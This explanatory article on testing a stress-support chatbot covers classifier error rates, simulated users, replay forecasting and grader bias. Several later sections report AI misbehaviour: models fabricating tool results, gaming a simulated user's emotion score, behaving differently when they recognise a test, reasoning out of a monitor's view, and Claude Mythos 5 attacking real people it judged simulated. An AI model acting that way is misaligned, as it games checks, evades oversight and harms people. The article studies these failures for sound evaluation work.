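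The trial couldn't show whether using ChatGPT makes people less lonely. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the change. The researchers also didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so the finding that heavy users ended up lonelier might reflect who chooses to chat for longer. Self-reports may not capture what people feel, as OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) adds, but they are still closer to it than a label on a transcript.

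The stress-support developer has no comparison group either. Some people would feel calmer after writing about their problems for half an hour, even if nobody read it, and a before-and-after comparison includes all of that improvement in the chatbot's measured effect.

### Small error rates and large numbers of flags

When Phang and colleagues applied the sub-classifiers message by message, they counted a conversation as positive if any message in it was. This is a natural rule, but false alarms add up. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages that contain no distress. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session with 20 user messages is

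1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

About 18% of sessions without any distress would count as distressed, or 91 out of 500. With 40 messages per session, the figure would be 33%. A chatbot that kept people talking longer would seem to have more distressed users even if nothing else differed. The developer avoids this problem by comparing single messages, but would run into it if it reported the share of sessions with distress.

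Phang and colleagues suggest a correction. If *m* of a session's *N* messages have flags, its score is the chance that a random sample of *K* of them contains at least one flag:

score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K),

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose *K* messages from *N*. With one flag in 20 messages and *K* = 5, the session scores 0.25 instead of 1. The average score of the sessions without distress falls from 18% to about 5%. The disadvantage is that a single genuine cry for help also scores 0.25. In the trial data, the correction lowered the scores of the heaviest users relative to the others but left the overall pattern similar.

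A second problem arises when the thing to be detected is rare. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases with a cue that the classifier flags, and *specificity* is the share of cases without it that the classifier leaves alone. Suppose a cue occurs in 2% of sessions, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. In 10,000 sessions, the results would be:

| | Cue present | Cue absent | Total |
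|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 160 | 490 | 650 |

Only 160 of the 650 flags, about a quarter, are correct. The flagged share is 6.5%, more than three times the true share.

The most serious cues are much rarer than 2%. OpenAI's announcement *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At a prevalence of 0.15%, about 2% of the flags from the classifier in the table would be correct. Raising its specificity to 0.999 would make slightly more than half of them correct.

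OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, using the example of a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It also warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates a lot. The announcement doesn't include the sensitivity or specificity of the classifiers that produced these estimates. If they wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, false alarms would account for two-thirds of the 0.15%.

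### How far clinicians agreed

OpenAI bases its estimates on written guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and the replies it does and doesn't want. They cover psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies from different models and agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time.

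Whether 71–77% agreement between clinicians is good depends on how often they would agree by chance. If each clinician approved half of the replies, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 71–77% agreement would correspond to a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.42 to 0.54. If each approved 80%, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI describes the agreement as fair but doesn't report what share of replies the clinicians approved.

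The clinicians were also judging the chatbot's replies, so their agreement doesn't show how consistently they would identify users in distress, which is what the stress-support developer's classifier has to do.

### Correcting the fall from 60% to 20%

If the developer knew the classifier's error rates, a correction would be simple. Let *p* be the true share of distressed messages, *f* the flagged share, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Flags come from distressed messages that the classifier catches and from other messages that it flags by mistake:

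f = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp).

Solving for *p* gives

p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. Applied to the developer's numbers, with invented error rates, it gives:

| Messages | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Truly distressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 60% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 73% |
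| Closing, with the same sensitivity | 20% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 20% |
| Closing, with lower sensitivity | 20% | 0.30 | 0.95 | 60% |

The same log could result from three different outcomes, depending on how well the classifier works on closing messages. If it works equally well at both ends of a session, distress falls from 73% to 20%, a larger drop than in the flagged rate. If its sensitivity drops to 0.30 in closing messages, distress falls only from 73% to 60%. If its sensitivity drops to about 0.25, distress does not fall.

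An emotion classifier may be less accurate on closing messages than on opening ones, because someone who opens with "I can't cope with these exams" may close with "thanks, I'll try that" and feel much the same. Testing the classifier on a mixture of messages wouldn't reveal this, since good performance on openings could hide bad performance on closings.

The developer would need to ask real users how they feel after their first and last messages, much as ConvApparel's shoppers reported their feelings for each turn, and then calculate the error rates separately for the two positions. A low sensitivity would also leave the corrected figure very uncertain. With Se = 0.30 and Sp = 0.95, the formula divides by 0.25, which quadruples any error in the flagged share. For 500 closing messages, a sampling error of about ±3.5 percentage points in the flagged share would become ±14 points in the corrected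 one, before counting uncertainty about the sensitivity itself.

### Labels for feelings that the developer wrote in

Sensitivity and specificity compare a classifier's labels with a true state. In a simulated session, the user profile is the nearest thing to a true state. If the profile describes the student as "sad and overwhelmed" and the classifier finds sadness in her opening message, the developer learns that a language model can follow an instruction and that a classifier can recognise the result, and would learn no more from a perfect classifier.

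The circularity is worse when the profile also describes how the emotion should change, as in "you are anxious, but you calm down when someone listens to you". Almost any chatbot will write something that counts as listening, and the simulated user will then write something calmer. The classifier flags less distress because the profile instructed the simulated user to calm down.

Leaving the sentence out helps, but the model still determines how a stressed person reacts, and its defaults seem to favour the chatbot. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) criticises existing simulated help-seekers as mostly cooperative and "easy", saying they resist advice and hold back too rarely. Its own simulator learned from Reddit support groups to produce a wider range of behaviour.

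The developer can measure how much the simulated user's instructions affect the results by changing them while keeping the chatbot the same. One set of profiles could say that the user calms down easily, another that the user rarely feels better after one conversation, and a third could leave this out. If the classifier flagged distress at the end of 10%, 55% and 20% of conversations, respectively, a sentence in the profile would have changed the result by more than most developers would expect from any improvement to the chatbot.

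### Simulated users that report a score

Some researchers skip the classifier and have the simulated user report its emotional state as a number. In *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, by Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), a language model receives a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting someone to listen without giving advice. After every reply from the chatbot, it does two things:

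1. It reasons about how the reply would affect this person and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100.
2. It writes the person's next message, using the new score and the reasoning behind it.

The simulated user's final score is used as the chatbot's grade. This has an advantage over classifying the text, since the simulated user can write a polite goodbye and still report a low score. But the scenario also includes rules, written beforehand by a language model, for how the simulated user reacts to different kinds of replies, so a high score partly reflects that the chatbot satisfied those rules.

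Zhang and colleagues present the score as a measure of how people feel after talking to a model. They support this with four checks:

- *Ratings of the relationship.* The emotion score correlated at 0.82 with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess relationships such as that between client and counsellor.
- *Ratings of the dialogue.* It correlated at 0.79 with ratings of how natural, attentive and emotionally deep the conversation was.
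- *Other models as the user.* When different language models played the user, they ranked ten chatbots similarly, with rank correlations from 0.84 to 0.94.
- *Human judgement.* Four people read 100 dialogue contexts and predicted whether the user's emotion would rise or fall. The simulator's direction matched theirs 85.3% of the time on average, while the people agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. After reading the simulator's reasoning, they judged its predicted changes reasonable 89.5% of the time.

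The first two correlations are much weaker evidence than they look. DeepSeek-V3, the same model that played the user, filled in the questionnaire in place of a client. It rated the simulated user's "inner thoughts" and also the dialogues. A model's explanation of its own score is very likely to fit the score. The third check shows that the ranking is fairly stable across models, but those models may share the same mistakes.

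Only the fourth check involved people, and it went well. However, the annotators were onlookers who had read the character's background and hidden intention, and the simulator's reasoning may have swayed their view of what was reasonable. Their answers support the claim that the simulator reacts as readers expect such a character to react. They don't show whether people who seek help react that way, and none of the four checks compared the score with reports from such people.

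*EMPA* (2026) uses one model to play the user and another to judge the replies. The judge rates whether recent replies met the user's emotional needs, cites the text that supports its rating and updates the user's state. The simulated user therefore doesn't rate its own feelings, and a tester can trace each change in its state to particular words. But the judge's rating of a reply also determines how the simulated user feels about it, so a person who is unmoved by a perfectly empathetic message would be hard to represent.

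### Improving a chatbot with the measure that scores it

So far, the developer has used the classifier only to describe the sessions. A developer who sees a flagged share of 20% will probably edit the chatbot's instructions, rerun the test and keep whichever version lowers it. After enough rounds, the remaining version will be good at lowering the flagged share, however it does so.

A new version of the AI can lower measured distress by helping people, or by ending every session with a request to name something good about the day. Closing messages would then mention sunshine and dinner with friends, and the classifier would find less distress in them, whatever the user felt. In terms of the correction above, the second method would lower the classifier's sensitivity rather than the distress. A developer can cause this unintentionally by choosing the version with the lowest measured distress.

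Training can do the same thing automatically and much faster. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used the emotion score from *Sentient Agent as a Judge* as a reward to train a small chat model. DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both the training and the test afterwards. The table shows the small model before and after training, alongside GPT-4o, a much stronger model that did not receive this training.

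| Model | Emotional-support benchmark | Everyday conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| Small model after training | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 79.9 | 80.9 |

The small model caught up with GPT-4o on the kind of conversation it had trained for, but it improved less in everyday conversations and stayed far behind. Part of the gain is therefore specific to the training setting. That part may be ordinary specialisation in emotional support, or the model may have learned what this particular simulated user rewards. The two tests can't distinguish these explanations because they used the same scoring method. *RLVER* calls the rewards "verifiable" because a reader can trace each score to written reasoning, but nobody checked the scores against a person's feelings. The researchers varied the simulated users' personalities and goals to make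 the reward harder to exploit, which should help if the users don't share the same weakness.

OpenAI's October work has a milder form of the problem because the company used its taxonomies both to teach the model and to measure its progress. OpenAI also had clinicians compare the replies, and they found 39–52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. This comparison is a useful check outside the automated scores, although the same pool of clinicians had written examples of ideal replies.

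The developer of the stress-support chatbot could keep one measure out of sight while making changes. A second classifier would be easy to add, but it might make the same errors as the first, just as the three models that labelled narrative passages seem to have shared errors with each other. Reports from real users would be better, as long as the developer doesn't start tuning the chatbot to improve those reports too.

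## What conversation logs can show, and testing by replaying them

Once people start using the stress-support chatbot, the developer will have logs of real sessions as well as the 500 simulated ones. The two sets of logs look the same but support different conclusions.

A log of simulated sessions accurately records the test, so reading it can show that the chatbot repeated itself, that a simulated student gave away a hidden fact, or that the grader missed a bad reply. The log contains no independent evidence about real users, because one language model wrote every user message from the developer's ten descriptions. Running more classifiers over the same 10,000 messages doesn't add any.

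Combining logs of real and simulated sessions can hide a problem. Suppose 100 of 500 simulated sessions (20%) ended with flagged distress, as did 45 of the first 100 real sessions. The combined rate is 145 in 600, or about 24%. That looks like a small rise from 20%, although the rate in real sessions is 45%.

### What real logs leave out

Logs of real use contain people's own words. The developer can use the logs to correct guesses about how long messages are, how early people mention a problem, and how many people leave after each reply. However, the logs cover only part of what happened.

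People who leave early write little and don't say why they left. Someone who closes the window after the third reply may feel better, may have given up, or may have had to be somewhere else. An analysis of long sessions alone leaves these people out, so its results can be far too favourable. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people send at least ten messages, and 20% of them show distress in their last message. The other 700 leave sooner, and 50% of them show distress in their last message. The rate for everyone is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 50%, or 41%.

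The logs exclude people who opted out of storage. Someone who wants to write about suicidal thoughts may be more likely than average to opt out, so the logs could underrepresent the users the developer most needs to know about. Each log also ends with the session, so if a user writes "I'll call my doctor tomorrow", it doesn't show whether they called.

Finally, a log contains only the replies the chatbot sent. Suppose the chatbot suggests a breathing exercise mainly to people who describe panic. Sessions with the exercise may then end with more distress than sessions without it, even if the exercise helped everyone who tried it. The developer could test whether the exercise helps by randomly assigning new users to a version with or without it, but this would expose people to an untested version. Replay gives part of the answer without that risk.

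### How replay works

*Replay* means giving a new model the opening of a logged conversation and letting it write the next reply. OpenAI published a large study of the method in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. *Sample openings.* A program picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
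2. *Regenerate the reply.* The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. *Audit.* An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. *Freeze the graders and predict.* The researchers settle on a grader prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and stop changing it. The share of new replies that the grader flags is the predicted rate after release.
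5. *Check.* If the company releases the model, the same graders score its real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates. They also look for kinds of misbehaviour missing from their list.

Suppose someone wrote to version A of the stress-support chatbot, "I haven't slept for three days and I don't see the point any more." The developer could give version B the same conversation up to and including that message and check whether B asks about suicidal thoughts. The person who wrote the message never sees B's reply.

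Because the program samples messages, a person who sent 40 of them is 40 times as likely to appear as a person who sent one. Sampling this way is right for the rate per reply that the study reports, but would be wrong for estimating what share of *people* receive a harmful reply.

Freezing the graders prevents anyone from adjusting them afterwards to make a forecast look better, but it doesn't make them accurate. If a grader catches only half of all harmful replies, the forecast and the later count can both be 10 per 100,000 replies when the true rate is 20.

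### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying information. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, use through other software (the API), the coding tool Codex and anything with a file attached. Its rates therefore describe only part of ChatGPT use.

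A GPT-5 model graded the replies for 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine included inventing tool results and claiming to work in the background. The researchers made forecasts for GPT-5.4 before seeing the outcomes, and reconstructed forecasts for earlier releases.

They compared replay with two simpler methods. One, which they call Challenging Prompts, uses real conversations chosen because they had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI already used this method in its published safety reports. The other method assumes each rate will be the same as the previous model's.

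Replay usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. Across three releases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six Challenging Prompts misses were ties on extremism, where its prompts had produced no unsafe replies from either the old or the new model. With smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. Only four of the 13 large changes came from the GPT-5.4 forecasts, and the rest were reconstructions.

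Predicted and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any method that distinguishes common behaviours from rare ones will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and about 0.87 for copying the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

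The study's main registered hypothesis was that replay would forecast better than assuming no change. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable the later count would be if the forecast were right. Replay did slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to replay about two times in three.

The table shows why the average came out that way. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

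| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, replay forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Replay predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, while assuming no change missed it. On fabricated facts, replay did worse than assuming no change, by about as much as it had done better on lies about tools. Replay also did worse on *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It underestimated this behaviour by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

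Williams and colleagues point out that replay came closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a no-change forecast is bound to be wrong by at least that much in those categories, and nobody knows beforehand which categories they will be. Replay came closer in only three of the nine more stable categories. Its typical error was still modest, with a median factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

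The stress-support developer would care most about emotional reliance, meaning here replies that encourage harmful dependence on the chatbot. Replay predicted a rate slightly below GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate was two and a half times as high. A developer who relied on the forecast would have released the model expecting no problem with emotional reliance.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and revised them on 20 April, after improving the method but before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, it corrected two mistakes, both of which had made replay look better. With the corrections, the p-value for the comparison with Challenging Prompts rose from 0.006 to 0.047, and the team says the final figure should not count as confirmation. OpenAI was also testing its own method on its own models, which is discussed in a later section.

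### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the test setting differs from the real product, or because people's conversations change between one model and the next. Let r(X → Y) be the rate when model X continues conversations from model Y, and r(X) the real rate once X is in use. Then

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left side compares the forecast with the real rate. The first factor on the right measures the effect of changed conversations by comparing the same model on old and new conversations in the same test setting. The second measures the effect of the setting by comparing GPT-5.4 in the test setting and in the product.

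In an invented case, the forecast is 12, a replay on GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 10, and the real rate is 30. The change in conversations makes the forecast too high by a factor of 1.2, and the test setting makes it too low by a factor of 3. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.5 overall.

The test setting caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error in the calculator hacking forecast. With a perfect setting, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can fix software more easily than predict how people's conversations will change. However, separating these two sources of error requires real conversations with the new model,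 so it can help explain a bad forecast only after release.

Rates also changed from week to week while the model stayed the same. In the median category, they varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, though OpenAI changed the models' instructions during those periods, which may explain part of the variation. For a stress-support chatbot, openings logged in August could be a poor guide to those in exam season.

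Replay is harder when the system uses tools. Letting an unreleased agent repeat a logged booking in the live database could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. In a separate test on 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI staff, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

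### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

*Test recognition* is a model's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares it to psychology studies, where people may behave differently because they know they are taking part. If a chatbot is more careful when it recognises a test, its results will overstate how safe it is in ordinary use.

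Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognized that it was being tested. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a session came from real use or from an evaluation. They searched the reasoning the model writes before replying for statements that it was in an alignment test. They also searched that text for any reasoning about oversight, which they call metagaming.

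| Sessions | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for exploiting flawed scoring | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

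Unlike the conventional tests, replay looks like real use on all three measures. The first column shows only that the model can recognise a test when asked, often from obvious signs such as an exam question. The other two columns are more relevant because they come from reasoning the model produced while doing the task.

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. A newer model continuing them might notice that the earlier replies aren't in its own style. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are somewhat reassuring. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, its reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use.

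Newer models make conventional tests harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 26.80% in the table, because the model and the tests differ, and because a model can consider whether it is being evaluated without concluding that it is.

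The same findings weaken any measure that relies on written reasoning. Without writing down its working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Such a model might also recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic has tried to detect this by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of its test transcripts, a judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of how the choices changed.

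The effect can be in either direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% to 53%). The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

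Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI, where all six models they studied behaved less safely in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured made a large one. A false description shifted the results in the opposite direction from a true one. A model that recognises a test may therefore do badly because it is wrong about what the test measures.

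A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as evidence of a real fault even when the model reasons that nothing is real. The stress-support developer should treat a careless reply the same way, even if the chatbot had reasoned that the user was probably a program.

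None of the tests in the table resembles a chat about stress, so they don't show how easily a model would recognise the developer's simulated users. Recognising them may not be hard, since even a simple program could usually tell ConvApparel's simulated shoppers from real ones. Once there are some real logs, the developer can give the chatbot's underlying model a mixture of real and simulated sessions and ask it which are tests. If it can tell them apart, the developer can then check whether recognising a test changes the chatbot's replies, for example by telling it in some simulated sessions that it is in a safety test.

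### What replay misses after the first reply

Replaying a log starts from messages that people wrote, so the developer doesn't have to guess how, for example, a stressed nurse would describe her week. It also keeps the log's mix of users, which the developer would otherwise have to choose.

Replay stops after one reply, because the person's next message in the log answers the old chatbot. If version A suggested a breathing exercise and the student wrote "I tried that already", her message makes no sense after version B has asked about her exams. Replay can therefore test whether B asks about suicidal thoughts at the right moment, but it can't test the developer's claim that the student feels better afterwards.

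The old chatbot also wrote all the earlier replies. Suppose version B tends to suggest the same exercise in every reply. If the tenth message of a session is replayed, B writes only the tenth reply and version A wrote the other nine, so the repetition never appears. Faults that build up over a session are easier to find with a simulated user, because the new chatbot writes its whole side of the conversation.

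Early departures also limit replay. If impatient people left version A after three replies, the logs contain no later messages from them. If version B keeps those people talking, it will receive messages unlike any in the replay.

A developer could combine the methods by taking the opening of a real conversation, letting the new chatbot reply, and having a simulated user continue. Everything after that first reply would then depend on the simulated user, which has the faults described earlier. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. But they were grading single replies for misbehaviour, whereas a developer who wants to measure a change in distress needs several turns.

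Neither method is much use for very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, a limit explained in the next section.

### Replay without private logs

The stress-support developer can't replay real conversations before anyone has used the chatbot, and outside testers usually have no access to a company's logs. Both could use WildChat, a public collection of a million real conversations. Its creators collected them from April 2023 to May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published.

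Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were right about which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. They are useful for a first look but too unreliable for choosing between two similar models.

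In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so if the forecast was 10 per 100,000 replies, the real rate could easily be 1 or 100. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools as for the others. About two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

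Outside testers usually can't read a model's reasoning either. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose much more for replies that concealed uncertainty. For most categories, the missing reasoning seems to matter less than the age and type of the conversations.

WildChat is public, so it can also be used to compare models from different companies, which don't share their own logs. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat openings, and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated test for serious misbehaviour, and the two tests ranked them almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.973). This is surprising, since Petri uses invented high-stakes scenarios and WildChat consists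 mostly of ordinary questions. The post raises the possibility that both tests measure general quality more than rare, serious faults.

An OpenAI model was also grading OpenAI's models against their competitors. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge the problem and repeated the grading with o3, which gave nearly the same ranking. But o3 is another OpenAI model and could share any bias toward the company's models, so a judge from a different company would have been a better check.

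For the stress-support chatbot, the developer could search WildChat for opening messages in which people describe stress and replay them. It helps that the conversations are short, because one with a single user message can be replayed without including an older model's replies. But the people in WildChat were writing to a general assistant and had agreed to publication, so they may have disclosed less than they would to a support service. A search for words such as "stressed" or "overwhelmed" would also miss the nurse who writes that she is just a bit tired.

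## Grading and counting simulated sessions

The stress-support developer calls the chatbot safe because a grader found no harmful reply in 500 sessions. But the grader may have missed harmful replies, and 500 sessions that reuse ten profiles provide less information than 500 sessions each with a different person.

### Rules and rubrics

Testers write a *rubric* to judge whether the chatbot asked clearly about suicidal thoughts, because fixed rules can't judge this. The rubric is a list of criteria with descriptions of good and bad behaviour, and a person or a language model applies it.

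VERA-MH tests how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Its rubric has five dimensions, including whether the chatbot notices signs of risk, asks a direct question to confirm the risk, and guides the user to human care. The chatbot's worst behavior on each dimension determines its rating. This suits a safety test, since an average could hide one dangerous reply among nineteen good ones.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked VERA-MH's graders on 90 simulated sessions from ten profiles. Three clinicians rated each session. They agreed with one another at 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, and a GPT-4o grader agreed with their majority view at 0.81. Each of the four graders tested gave nearly the same ratings when run again (0.92 to 0.98).

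These graders were weaker on the most important rating, catching only 77–85% of the cases that most of the clinicians rated as having a high potential for harm. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between the best rating and the worst. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), an earlier grader was more lenient than clinicians, and the team then worked on making it stricter.

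### Agreement with people

Many studies report agreement as Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a test of clarifying conversations about computational science, one grader matched the human label for "memory consistency" in 84% of cases, but its kappa was only 0.20. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement.

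Agreement tends to be higher when the criteria are concrete. With written rubrics for spoken conversations, the graders in *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) had kappas of 0.77 to 0.87. In *ToolTurns* (2026), the kappa was 0.68 for task completion and 0.53 for dialogue quality. People also find it hard to agree on quality. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts who rated conversations about conflict resolution and project management had kappas of 0.45 to 0.64 with one another, and the language model did about as well.

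A grader with moderate agreement may still be good enough to choose between systems. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), the kappa for coherence was 0.51, but the grader picked the better system in 84% of the pairs where people's ratings differed significantly.

Several graders can also vote. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) had three models apply seven yes-or-no criteria to replies to users with signs of psychosis. The models' kappas with human raters were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, and the majority vote's was 0.74, just below the best grader's. But a developer without human labels wouldn't know which grader was best, and voting avoids relying on the worst one alone.

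### Whether graders prefer their own model's answers

A developer may well use the same language model for the chatbot and the grader. The grader may then show *self-preference*, a tendency to rate its own model's output too highly.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the measure of self-preference is

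(average rank from the other seven graders) − (rank from its own model).

If the other graders rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, that model's self-preference is 2 places. All eight graders ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol (2.94 places) and smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B (0.32). Removing the rubric or revealing the models' names hardly changed the average. The gap was about half as large in consultations with a simulated patient.

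This comparison can't establish which grader was right, because the physicians' review of the answers is incomplete. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided that problem by using criteria that a program can check. On coding tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. Both error rates were small, since GPT-5 was the most accurate grader on those tasks, at 97%.

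For medical chats, Pombal and colleagues used a panel of models as the reference and found that self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were especially prone to it, which is a problem for grading support chatbots. But some graders, including Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Haiku 4.5, were harder on their own answers than on others'.

Other researchers think much of the apparent self-preference is confusion. A model that can't answer a question may also be bad at judging answers to it, and so pick its own wrong answer by mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the grader's own poor answer with a similarly poor one from another model. If the grader prefers that answer just as often, there is no self-preference. This comparison accounted for about 90% of the self-preference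 measured by earlier methods, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then grade the selections. The models showed no preference for their own selections once the analysis accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the graders. But they gave a selection about 4.9 out of 7 when the prompt called it "your own selection" and 4.5 when it named "another language model" as the source, regardless of who had made it.

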